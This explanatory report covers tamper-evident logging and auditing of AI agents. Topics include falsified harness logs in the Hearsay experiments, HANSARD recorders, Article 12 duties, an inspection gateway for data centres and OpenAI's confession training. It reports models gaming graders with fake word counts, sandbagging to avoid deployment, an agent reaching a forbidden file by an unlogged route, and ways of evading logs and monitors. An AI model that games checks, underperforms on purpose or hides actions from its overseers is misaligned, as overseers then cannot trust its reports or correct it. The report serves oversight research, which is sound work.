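Sello's receipts would give the shop owner a second record of her agent's bank payment, but the agent's other seven actions took place on the host's machine. For those she depends on the *harness*, the software that runs the model's tool calls and usually also writes the log. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined the source code of sixteen harnesses and found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the harness itself. Thirteen kept nothing suitable. Three kept a log that the harness only adds to, and one of those included a checksum, which the same harness computes. The researchers call such a log hearsay, after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of its conduct doesn't prove it. (Language models did the examining, and a model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.)

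### A false log with a valid hash chain

To see what a hash chain would add, the researchers built one into the log of aider, a coding assistant. They then changed aider to write false log entries as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's first reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph, which the model had never written, saying that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because aider computed each hash from whatever it had just written to the log.

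A second log, kept outside aider, revealed all 28. A proxy between aider and the model recorded every request and reply, and a separate program recorded every process that started and every file that changed. The researchers checked the outside log for replies that aider had left out of its own log, and checked aider's log for passages absent from the outside log, which aider had invented or changed.

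The comparison also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, the bug-fixing program whose traces Agent Flight Recorder replayed, accepts one tool call at a time. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the model sent 412 tool calls, and 37 of them were missing from SWE-agent's saved logs. The model had sent 21 of these together with other calls, and 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent doesn't accept. The other two are unexplained. SWE-agent rejected the calls and reported this to the model, but logged neither the calls nor the rejections. This wasn't malicious, and a rejected call does no damage, but the shop owner would still want to know if the agent had asked for the payroll file and been refused, as in her record 5.

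Carefully reading a single log is a poor substitute for comparing two logs of the same events. Dai and colleagues altered one entry in copies of 115 logs and gave three language models the copies and the originals, one at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each flagged 49% of the altered copies, but Sonnet flagged 5% of the originals and DeepSeek flagged 20%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview flagged 85% of the copies and 42% of the originals. Human volunteers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the copies and 10% of the originals. Missing replies were even harder to detect. When asked directly whether aider's logs were faithful, Sonnet doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 complete ones.

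### Harder tests

The 28 aider runs were the easiest test because the researchers knew exactly what was false. An auditor would get one unfamiliar log and would need rules written in advance. These rules split the log into pieces to match against the outside log and exempt some text that the harness may properly write without sending it to the model. For example, the output of a run's last tool never goes back to the model because the run is over.

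| Logs | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged for added or changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Aider, logging falsely as it ran | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Five harnesses with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| Three harnesses with GPT-5.5, all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

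The exemptions make a large difference. With only the exemptions named in advance, the check wrongly flagged 37 of the DeepSeek logs. The researchers cut this to 1 by adding exemptions after reading the logs, which is not a fair test. The GPT-5.5 results are more convincing because the rules and exemptions were final before the first run. However, the 52 in those results includes five omissions that the original scoring script missed because it couldn't decode one harness's database.

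The last column also leaves out the check for missing text, which flagged 21 of the 140 unaltered GPT-5.5 logs. In 15 of them, SWE-agent had dropped tool calls. In the other 6, the coding program cline had stored long files in shortened form. An auditor would have to investigate all 21 to learn the cause of each flag.

Next, the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Pro the rules, the exemptions and the outside log, and asked it to insert one false entry into each of 100 logs. The check caught all 65 entries that contained new wording. The other 35 reused genuine text, and all passed because the check tested only whether the text had ever gone through the proxy. A harness that falsifies its log could therefore copy a genuine "all tests pass" from the morning and place it after a change that broke the tests. The researchers wrote a stricter rule, which generally lets each outside entry match only one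 entry in the log. It caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered cline logs.

Comparing the log with the model's messages doesn't help if the harness also gives the model false information. In 11 runs of another harness, the researchers replaced a failed test's output with a pass before it reached either the model or the log, so both logs of the conversation contained the same false result. But the outside record of processes included the test program's exit code, which shows whether the program succeeded. Checking the exit code exposed all 11 altered runs and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

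The design's biggest limitation is that it assumes an honest operator, since whoever runs the machine could rewrite the outside log too. In the shop, the operator is the host, so an outside log under its control would be worth little to the owner. The model's provider could help, because it may keep its own copies of the messages. For the 708 model calls in the main GPT-5.5 test, the provider's copies matched the outside log byte for byte. In later runs with two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. The owner would also have to get the copies directly from the provider, or the host could withhold them. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was both operator and provider, so its copies would not have been independent.

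All the evidence comes from coding tasks that lasted at most seven minutes. The rules would have to handle more kinds of text in longer runs.

### Why a valid log can still be incomplete

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, prove that no signature or hash chain could have solved aider's problem. Their proof compares two histories that leave the same records. In the shop, suppose the host claims that the agent opened only files it was allowed to open:

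1. In one history, the agent asks for the payroll file, gets a refusal and stops. The claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent gets the refusal, opens the file by another route and closes it, and the logging program never records either action. The claim is false.

The log has the same six entries in both histories, so the hashes and signatures are the same too, as is any anchor lodged with an outside party. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be everything the auditor receives in each history, and let $V$ be the rule that turns records into a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Then

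$$L_1 = L_2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad V(L_1) = V(L_2).$$

A *sound* rule never labels a false claim "supported" or a true claim "contradicted". It must return "undecidable" in both histories, because "supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

This explains the 14 aider runs with a missing reply, because each of those logs could have come from a run in which the model never sent that reply. The same reasoning applies to invented text, because a log with a false paragraph is identical to the log of a run in which the model wrote that paragraph.

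A second record helps only if a forbidden action would have changed it, so the bank's receipts can't support a claim about files on the host's disk.

The proof counts a rule as sound only if it is never wrong. Auditors of company accounts check samples and accept some risk of error, but Zhao and colleagues don't consider this approach. The shop owner could gain some confidence in the logging program by having the agent perform known actions at random times and checking that they all appear in the log. However, the host might recognise her tests, as the operator of a certificate log can recognise Google's.

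### The fourth email

Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm's agent emails documents and the firm claims that a person approves every external email. They restate this claim precisely enough to check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had a permission naming the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person had approved it beforehand.

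An authorization server logs permissions, a mail gateway logs deliveries, and the agent keeps its own signed, hash-chained log. The gateway's log shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account. The agent's log passes verification but contains only three.

| Email | In the agent's log | Permission on the server | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Yes | Approved beforehand, for the same recipient and file | Meets the policy |
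| tx-23 | Yes, with a confirmation in the chat window | None, and the server's log is complete | Breaks the policy |
| tx-31 | Yes | Unknown, because the server lost its log for that hour | Undecidable |
| Fourth email | No | None that matches | Undecidable |

The fourth email has no matching permission, so it looks like a violation, but the gateway's entry shows only which account sent it. The agent may have used a route that its log doesn't cover, or the log may have lost the entry. A person may also have used the same account, in which case the claim doesn't apply to that email. If the gateway recorded which program had connected to it, the auditor could probably tell whether the agent sent the email.

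Email tx-23 alone disproves the claim for the whole of March, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor would need evidence of every such email the agent sent and a valid permission for each one.

This gives a dishonest firm a reason to lose records when it expects a bad verdict. If the server had also lost the log entries needed to judge tx-23, the verdict on the claim would have changed from "contradicted" to "undecidable". Zhao and colleagues would report a lost log as a failure of record-keeping, separate from the verdict, but they leave open who should bear the uncertainty. It seems fairest to put it on the firm that had the duty to keep the record, because otherwise the firm could gain by deleting evidence.

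The method also assumes that the gateway and the server accurately record what passes through them, and that the agent's team can't alter their records. In the example, the firm's own IT department supplies the gateway's log and its identity team supplies the server's. These records can protect the firm's management from a dishonest agent team, but they give a customer much less protection from a dishonest firm. The model also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them. Dai and colleagues' aider runs show that this assumption is not always safe. Zhao and colleagues haven't tested their method on real or simulated records.

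### Numbering actions as they happen

A second record can support a claim of completeness only if every relevant action has to pass its recorder. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose recorders at five points for systems in which several agents work together:

- calls to a model
- calls to a tool
- messages between agents
- writes to an agent's memory
- handing a task to another agent

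Each recorder keeps its signing key in a trusted execution environment. It numbers its entries separately for each channel, links them in a hash chain and continuously publishes Merkle roots to a public log. If a number is missing, an alarm goes off when the next entry arrives, and the system can hold an agent's action until a person approves it.

In the shop, records 6 and 7 cover the opening and closing of the payroll file. The numbers the owner sees depend on when those records disappear.

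| What happened to the two payroll records | Numbers the owner receives | Is there a gap? |
|---|---|---|
| The recorder numbered them and the host delivered them | 1 to 8 | No |
| The recorder numbered them and the host dropped them | 1 to 5, then 8 | Yes, 6 and 7 are missing |
| The recorder never numbered them | 1 to 6 | No |

In the last case, the agent's final action gets number 6 instead of 8, and the log looks complete. This can happen if the agent finds a route that no recorder covers. Sardianos and colleagues describe the five points as ones an agent can't bypass "without failing to act at all", but they acknowledge as a limitation that an effect through an unrecorded channel leaves no gap. An agent might also use one tool call to start a script that opens a hundred files. A recorder that counts tool calls would give the whole script one number.

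A dishonest recorder could also skip an action and give its number to the next one. The designers accept that they can't defeat such a recorder within one organisation, so HANSARD requires independent recorders in different organisations before an investigator may name a responsible party. An investigator can compare the recorders' entries. If the model's provider recorded a request to open the payroll file and the host's recorder had no matching tool call, the owner would know to ask why. Dai and colleagues' comparison of two logs worked in much the same way.

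Before the agents start work, HANSARD also has the organisation deploying them sign and publish a list of the channels that its recorders cover and those it knows they don't. An investigator who couldn't find a record could then tell whether anyone had promised to keep it. This is useful and takes little effort, although the list would omit any channel that nobody thought of.

HANSARD is so far only a design, which its paper calls "an architecture, not a system". The paper has no measurements of how many omissions it would catch, how often it would raise false alarms, or whether recording at all five points would be practical. One alarm, meant to detect a harmful task spread over interchangeable agents, could also go off whenever a company keeps spare agents for reliability. The Hearsay experiment gives a rough idea of the overhead at one of the five points. Dai and colleagues measured a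 median delay of about 1.2 milliseconds for each model call through their proxy. Their full outside log, which included copies of the harness's own log, took up 2.8 times as much space as the logs it checked.

### The logging duty in Article 12

Figuera thinks Sello could satisfy the logging duty in *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes these logs must serve: to help identify risks and substantial modifications, to support monitoring of the system once it is on the market, and to let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

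The duty doesn't apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Many agents may never have to comply, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it does, and an agent that handles a shop's invoices probably wouldn't qualify.

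Article 12 lists required log entries only for remote biometric identification. appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for developers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. Zhao and colleagues add that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, or who should write them. The harness can therefore be the log's only writer. A log with SWE-agent's fault would still consist of automatically recorded events, though a regulator could argue that it fails to serve the article's three purposes.

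A complete log may also lack the information needed to answer a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two agents in one organisation. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. An ordinary log records both permitted actions, but not whether information from the documents ended up in a message. To show this, the log would have to mark the documents as confidential and link each message to its sources. Janssen finds that Article 12 does not, on its face, require either. He has designed an experiment to test whether experts need this information, but reports no results.

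Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Two standards on AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, were still going through approval in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues suggest official guidance that each organisation should name a second writer for every kind of consequential action and routinely compare the two records. The bank could be the second writer for the shop's payments. For the payroll file, either the host would have to let someone else's recorder run on its machine or the owner would have to keep the file elsewhere.

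## A network gateway that commits to a data centre's traffic

A customer who wants a second record of what an agent does on its host's machine needs a recorder that the agent's work can't avoid. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose one for an entire data centre in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every cable between the AI computers and the outside world and give an inspector hashes of everything that goes in or out.

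The proposal is meant for agreements on AI between rival governments. Suppose the United States and China both promise to run only models that have passed certain safety tests. Each wants evidence of what the other's data centres are running, and has no reason to believe a declaration from the operator. But the operator won't let a foreign inspector see its models, code or customers' messages. The inspector therefore has to check records without seeing them, unlike in nuclear test monitoring, where recipients can read the signed data that comes from a host state.

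The gateway provides evidence about whether the operator has declared its work truthfully, but it doesn't determine whether that work is allowed.

### One packet and its hash

Suppose a customer has asked a chatbot a question, and part of the answer is leaving the data centre in a packet. The packet consists of its contents and a header with delivery information.

1. The packet leaves the AI server and reaches the gateway, the only way out of the building. The data centre hasn't yet encrypted it for the internet.
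2. The gateway holds the packet for a few milliseconds, overwrites the parts of the header that the operator could otherwise choose freely, and releases it on a fixed schedule.
3. The inspector's processor in the gateway hashes the packet's contents together with those of its neighbours. The packet goes on to the customer.
4. The hash goes to the inspector over a separate fibre. The operator gets a copy of everything on that fibre and can't change it unnoticed. Both sides record when the hash arrives, so neither has to rely on the other's clock.
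5. The operator stores the original data, including the customer's question.
6. Weeks later, the inspector picks this hash and demands the data behind it. The operator sends the data to a separate checking facility.
7. The facility runs the declared model on the question again, rebuilds the packets and hashes them. The inspector learns only whether the result matches.

The hash commits the operator to the original traffic, so the operator can't meet the demand by substituting a more innocent conversation. The hash is less useful for convincing a third country, which would have to rely on each side's claims about which hashes went over the fibre. The operator could fix this by countersigning a Merkle root of each day's hashes.

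The checking facility has to keep secrets from the inspector and still give results that the inspector believes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the inspector supply and run the facility's computers, while the operator controls what leaves the building.

Each hash covers a group of packets. Suppose a group has 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and a 120-token answer leaves just before a 70-token one. The group's hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator needs both conversations to answer a challenge. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more computation to repeat for each challenge. With one hash a month, answering a challenge would mean repeating a month of computation.

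Hashing packets in groups of 100 also stops the inspector from working out the text by hashing likely candidates. If each hash covered one token, the inspector would have only about 200,000 candidates to try. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one chip as fast as a Bitcoin-mining chip could recover even a likely phrase of fewer than seven tokens within a month.

### Glass instead of a trusted chip

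There may be no processor that both governments trust, because a processor's designer or manufacturer could have built in a back door that no inspection would find and no software update could remove. Cankaya and colleagues therefore let each government supply its own processors and monitor the other's, although a gateway with a single trusted processor would be simpler.

They watch the traffic through passive optical splitters. To make one common type, the manufacturer fuses two glass fibres and stretches them until some of the light in one crosses into the other. A splitter has no power supply, memory or program, so an attacker has little to subvert. An optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction, stops anyone from sending signals back along the path of the copied light.

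The operator's main fear is that the inspector's processor will send out secrets along with the hashes. The operator has the original data, so it can compute every hash itself, compare it with the copy from the splitter, and detect anything else on the fibre. The timing of the hashes could also carry information, so they pass through an operator-owned device that forwards them at regular intervals.

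But the operator could program that device to alter hashes. Another splitter behind it lets the inspector's processor compare the device's output with its input. The processor also needs a way to report a mismatch to the inspector, since its messages go through the operator's device. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sets out, for comment, a later design in which the hashes are signed, so an altered hash would fail the inspector's check. The signature method would have to leave the processor no free choice, or the processor could hide data in the signatures, as Simmons described. That design also has several processors from different suppliers compute each hash and compare results.

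The gateway needs random numbers for the headers, because attackers can hijack connections whose numbers they can predict. If either side alone chose the numbers, it could hide messages in them. The two sides therefore generate the numbers together, much as Bennett proposed for combining beacons. They do this in bulk beforehand to avoid delaying packets.

As with a supervised alarm line, the inspector notices if the operator's device stops passing on hashes, but has trouble telling sabotage from a fault. An agreement could require the gateway to block all traffic until the hashes resume. However, an inspector could then unplug its own receiver to shut down a rival's data centre. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any verification tool that can also enforce the rules, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

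### How many records to check

The inspector can't repeat all of a data centre's work, so it challenges a random sample. Suppose that a share $p$ of the records is false, meaning that the operator's declared work doesn't account for them. One random challenge misses the false records with probability $1-p$, and $k$ challenges all miss them with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

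$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

For $p = 0.001$ and $k = 3{,}200$ this gives

$$1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 0.96.$$

The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a sample of 3,200 works as well for a trillion records as for a million, provided that the same share is false and the operator can't predict which records will be chosen. When the false share $p$ is small, a 96% chance of finding at least one false record requires about $3.2/p$ challenges, so if false records are ten times rarer, ten times as many challenges are needed.

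| False records | Challenges for a 96% chance of catching one | Chance of catching one with 3,200 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 320 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,200 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 32,000 | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 320,000 | 3% |

These figures assume that the checking facility recognises every false record it is given. If it recognises only half of them, the inspector needs twice as many challenges.

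Random checks will almost certainly miss a single false record. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips that sends out 200 million packets a second, the upper estimate in the proposal, would produce about 170 billion hashes a day, one for every 100 packets. With 3,200 challenges, the chance of checking a particular hash is about 1 in 54 million. Random checks are therefore suited to finding a model that secretly serves many users, but nearly useless for finding one forbidden conversation.

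The odds are much better if the inspector knows when to look. If there had been a gateway at the data centre from which OpenAI's model entered the Medicare portal, an inspector could have taken the times from Services Australia's server logs and demanded all the data for those seconds. At 40 gigabytes a second, a checking facility could have searched that data for requests to the portal, and the hashes would have shown whether OpenAI had left anything out. For encrypted traffic, OpenAI would also have had to supply the keys. But the gateway does not flag suspicious traffic, so somebody would have had to notice the intrusion first.

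The table understates the risk of repeated cheating, because the chance of being caught grows with each round. An operator who falsifies 1 record in 10,000 has a 27% chance of being caught in one round of 3,200 challenges and a 96% chance over ten rounds. Cankaya bases the later design on this cumulative risk. A government that wants to stay in the agreement has to hide every violation, because the inspector needs to catch only one. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

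The argument works only if a failed check shows cheating, but a flipped bit or a mistake in the checking software can also produce a mismatch. If 1 honest record in 10,000 fails for such reasons, then in each round an honest operator has a 27% chance of at least one failure. The parties need to agree in advance on a rule for such failures, as they do for gaps in a log. Cankaya wants them to measure the usual false alarms beforehand and agree on steps of further disclosure that end in a finding of either error or malice. Those steps are still an open question in the design. Data that the operator claims to have lost should also count as a failed check, so that the operator never gains by losing records.

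### Storage, delay and cost

Cankaya and colleagues base their estimates on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of formatting. Sending tokens this way is very wasteful, so the figures are upper limits for a cluster that serves text.

| What someone has to keep for a year | Amount |
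|---|---|
| The operator's original data | About 1,260 petabytes |
| The inspector's hashes, one for each packet | About 200 petabytes |
| The inspector's hashes, one for each 100 packets | About 2 petabytes |

A petabyte is a million gigabytes. At €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the operator's share comes to about €22.5 million, which the designers estimate is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. This covers the drives for one copy of the data, but not servers, electricity or spares. However, compression and more efficient formatting could shrink the data by several orders of magnitude.

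In the designers' main example, the fixed release schedule holds packets for up to 10 milliseconds, though elsewhere they allow up to 100. A chatbot's users would hardly notice a 10-millisecond delay, because a model takes about 30 milliseconds to produce a token. Hashing could also keep up with the traffic, since about an eighth of a reprogrammable chip that costs $4,000 or less could hash 410 gigabits a second, and the whole cluster sends out 320.

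The designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with fairly little spent on parts. For a complete verification system, Cankaya's later paper sets a target cost of less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%.

The gateway is only a design, so none of these figures comes from a working one. Its designers have run a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 8,000 times less than the cluster's estimated output. Components like the gateway's already exist. The German stock exchange uses dozens of similar network taps to record trades, and other researchers have built devices that rewrite packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The designers say skilled attackers should test the whole system, but nobody has done this yet.

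### What has to be true of the building

The hashes are of little use if data can leave by another route. Someone has to guard the site, which the operator owns, for as long as the agreement lasts. Cankaya proposes that the parties continuously monitor who enters, which equipment they touch, the cables of the inspector's devices and the outer perimeter. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or sound signals and send the inspector only an alarm. Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters and other simple parts. Much of the difficulty therefore lies outside the device, in security work that the gateway paper leaves to others.

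Even in a perfectly guarded building, the gateway records only what crosses the boundary. An operator could train a forbidden model and keep it inside. In the shop, the agent could open the payroll file on the host's own disk without sending a packet. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that the gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, not to stop the work itself. Finding that work would take further taps inside the data centre, or an account of how the operator used all its computing time. If the declared work has been checked and fills nearly all the available hours, little time is left for anything else. The gateway also doesn't address data centres that the inspector doesn't know about.

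The checks also depend on reproducing computations closely enough to compare the results. A language model can give slightly different results when the same question runs on other hardware or alongside other questions, because rounding errors depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. The checking facility therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest operator could hide information in them. In the worst case, with 200,000 chips fully occupied and all their output under the operator's control, the designers estimate a leak of about 40 megabits a second. At that rate, the operator could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The designers consider this by far the largest remaining gap.

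Exact repetition would close most of this gap. Cankaya and colleagues point to software released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2026, which gives identical results each time, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would then have to log details such as which questions ran together, and the checking facility would need the same type of chip or software that faithfully imitates it. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that imitating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as using them, so imitation would be practical only for very small samples.

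### Reporting from the chips themselves

An AI chip with a trusted execution environment could also sign a certificate recording which model it ran and on what data. These certificates would give the inspector much more direct evidence of the chip's work than a gateway would, and would also cover work whose results never leave the data centre.

The drawback is that the inspector has to trust the chip. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips, or of the next generation, would withstand a determined government that has the chips in its own buildings. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A faulty gateway would be far cheaper to replace, and operators can add gateways to existing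 data centres.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) takes a similar view of chips. It says software backed by trusted execution environments would be fairly quick to deploy and might be secure enough for a government regulating its own companies, since they would struggle to hide a major effort to break it. Between rival states, the software would be a stopgap. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this approach as needing research before regulators can rely on it for AI chips.

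Network taps weren't ready in 2025 either. The strongest ones Baker and colleagues considered would sit between AI chips, where a single tap might have to handle a terabyte a second, 25 times the estimated output of the 100,000-chip cluster. They would also require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Cankaya adds in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that it is unclear whether the light on such internal links would still be strong enough after passing through a splitter without amplification. A gateway at the data centre's exit avoids most of these problems but captures much less of the traffic.

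*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviewed verification methods, most of which needed years of research. Scher and Thiergart thought one intermediate option, a secure processor attached to each existing AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure, could be designed and tested in under two years. They also expected physical inspections to make up for much of the missing technology.

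Baker and colleagues concluded that governments could probably get around both chip-based and network-based checks until research had advanced substantially. They found that staff interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers were the methods closest to ready. These would also make a gateway harder to evade, because an operator would need people to lay a secret cable out of the building, and any of them might tell the inspector.

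## OpenAI's confessions: carrying a model's report about itself

The systems described so far record what an AI system does from outside. They don't record whether the model took a shortcut deliberately or misunderstood its instructions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes an early method for getting the model to report this itself. After answering, the model produces a *confession*, a second output in which it states whether its answer followed its instructions.

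OpenAI trained, ran and questioned the model, so no outside party carried the confessions. If the shop owner's host ran the model, the host could read every confession first and decide which ones to pass on.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way:

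1. The model answers a request, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other qualities.
2. A system message, a kind of instruction that normally comes from whoever deploys the model, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts.
4. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score has no effect on the score for the answer.

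A model that cheats therefore keeps whatever reward the cheating earned, and gets more reward for admitting it. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reported that it hadn't met the word counts.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that learns to cheat the grader of its answers shouldn't also learn to cheat the grader of its confessions. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance. The trick is then rewarded more often. A lie in the confession might also work half the time, but the model can easily show how it tricked the tests. If the grader accepts such admissions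 more than half the time, honesty is rewarded more often than lying. OpenAI tried this with an answer grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool that grader, but by the end of training it confessed to nearly all its failures.

The argument is weaker when a confession leaves something out. A grader can easily check a fault that the model admits, but checking that there was no worse fault may be as hard as checking the original answer. A capable model might therefore score well by admitting only a minor fault.

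### How often the model admitted misconduct

Averaged over OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers. The failure rate among answers that broke the instructions is higher. It would be 8.8% if half of all answers broke them, and 22% if a fifth did.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research by DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model confessed to at least half of its misconduct in 11 of 12 tests. For five tests of hallucination, meaning false statements that a model makes up, it gives a breakdown:

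| | Confessed | Didn't confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Didn't hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, but also confessed falsely after about 21% of its clean answers. (The four shares add up to only 95.3%, so both rates are approximate.)

False confessions matter more when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers a day, ten of which contain a real violation. At the same two rates, a regulator would receive about nine true confessions and 205 false ones each day. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke misbehaviour, and the false rate in ordinary work may be much lower. If it isn't, a deployer would have a legitimate reason to filter the confessions before forwarding them, and could give the same reason for suppressing a true one.

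Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. The training made the model more likely to state plainly that its misbehaviour broke an instruction. The exception was a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, in which the model learned that it wouldn't be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers but not that it did so to stay below the limit. The researchers call most of these cases borderline, though a regulator would probably care more about the motive than the wrong answers.

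If a model has had no special training, its confession may depend heavily on how someone asks for it. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) measured confession rates for 14 kinds of planted misbehaviour, using three versions of the question. The rates varied greatly with both the misbehaviour and the question. A control model with no planted misbehaviour also produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession, whose details came largely from the question.

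### From the model to a regulator

In commercial use, a confession might take this path:

model → serving software → deployer's application → developer → regulator

The serving software loads the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), assembles the prompt and returns the text. If it never prompts the model for a confession, the model won't produce one. The deployer's application, such as the shop's invoice agent, can delete or reword a confession. The developer can also leave it unsent, as OpenAI did for weeks with its own finding in the Medicare case.

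A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep a copy of the confession before the deployer's application receives it. If another company runs the model on its own machines, the developer sees only what that company sends back.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a signature for cases where the recipient trusts the server but not the software in between. The server signs a hash of the request together with a hash of the answer, and can include a nonce from the client. If the answer arrives in pieces, a hash chain reveals missing, reordered or changed pieces, and a signature on the last piece reveals truncation. The client can also require a signature, in which case a server that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

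With such a signature, the deployer couldn't reword a confession unnoticed, though it could still withhold it entirely. In Guan's design the client chooses the nonce, but here the client is the deployer's application, so the regulator should supply the nonce instead. Guan has tested a prototype only on local machines. He says the signature doesn't prove which weights ran, that no hidden prompt existed, or that the output is true.

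### Why the model can't keep its own key

The model can't securely sign its own confessions because it has nowhere to hide a signing key from the host. If the key is in the prompt, the serving software put it there. If training has somehow built the key into the weights, the host can copy the file that contains it. If the model calls a signing tool, the tool and its key are on the host's machine. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, point out that anyone with enough privileges on an ordinary server can read the prompt, the output and the weights in memory.

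Even a signing key that the host couldn't read wouldn't be enough. The host decides what the model sees, so it could show the model a false record of the morning in which the agent only paid invoices, ask for a confession, and get a genuine signature on a report that admits no wrongdoing. It could also run a second copy of the model and use whichever report it preferred.

The signer must therefore control both the model's input and the signing key. It can be a serving system run by a party the recipient trusts, or a trusted execution environment on the host's machine.

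### What a trusted execution environment can sign

On recent AI servers, the environment covers the main processor, the AI chips and the connections between them. According to Asad and Grunseid, the hardware encrypts memory with keys that the host's operating system never has, detects tampering with that memory, and signs a measurement of the software loaded at the start. A recipient checks this signed statement, called an *attestation*, against the manufacturer's keys.

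For a confession, the environment could sign

$$s = \mathrm{Sign}_k\big(H(c),\,H(w),\,H(x),\,H(y),\,n,\,i\big),$$

where $c$ is the serving code, $w$ the weights, $x$ the full input, $y$ the confession, $n$ the recipient's nonce and $i$ a counter that goes up with every run.

| Signed value | What the recipient can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The approved serving program ran | The program may have a flaw |
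| Weights | The declared model produced the text | Someone has to publish the correct hash |
| Input | The model saw exactly this text | The text may describe events that never happened |
| Output | Nobody changed the confession | The confession may be false |
| Nonce | The run took place after the recipient chose the nonce | The host may deliver the result late |
| Counter | How many runs came before | Runs outside the environment don't count |

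Recent designs include most of these values. *KNOX* (2026) binds the weights, input and output of each model call to an attestation from the AI chip, so that nobody can replace a model without detection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) includes the recipient's nonce and a fixed system prompt. It hashes the weights once at startup, reuses that hash for every answer, and relies on the environment to protect the weights in memory after that.

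The hash has to cover everything that shapes the confession. OpenAI trained the same weights to answer and to confess, whereas *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an *adapter*, a small set of additional weights, to report honestly. The adapter is switched off during the model's main work so that the honesty training doesn't affect that work. But a host could leave it off during the confession too, and a hash of the main weights alone wouldn't reveal this. *Trusted Model Environment* includes its own adapter in the hash.

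### Changing what the model sees

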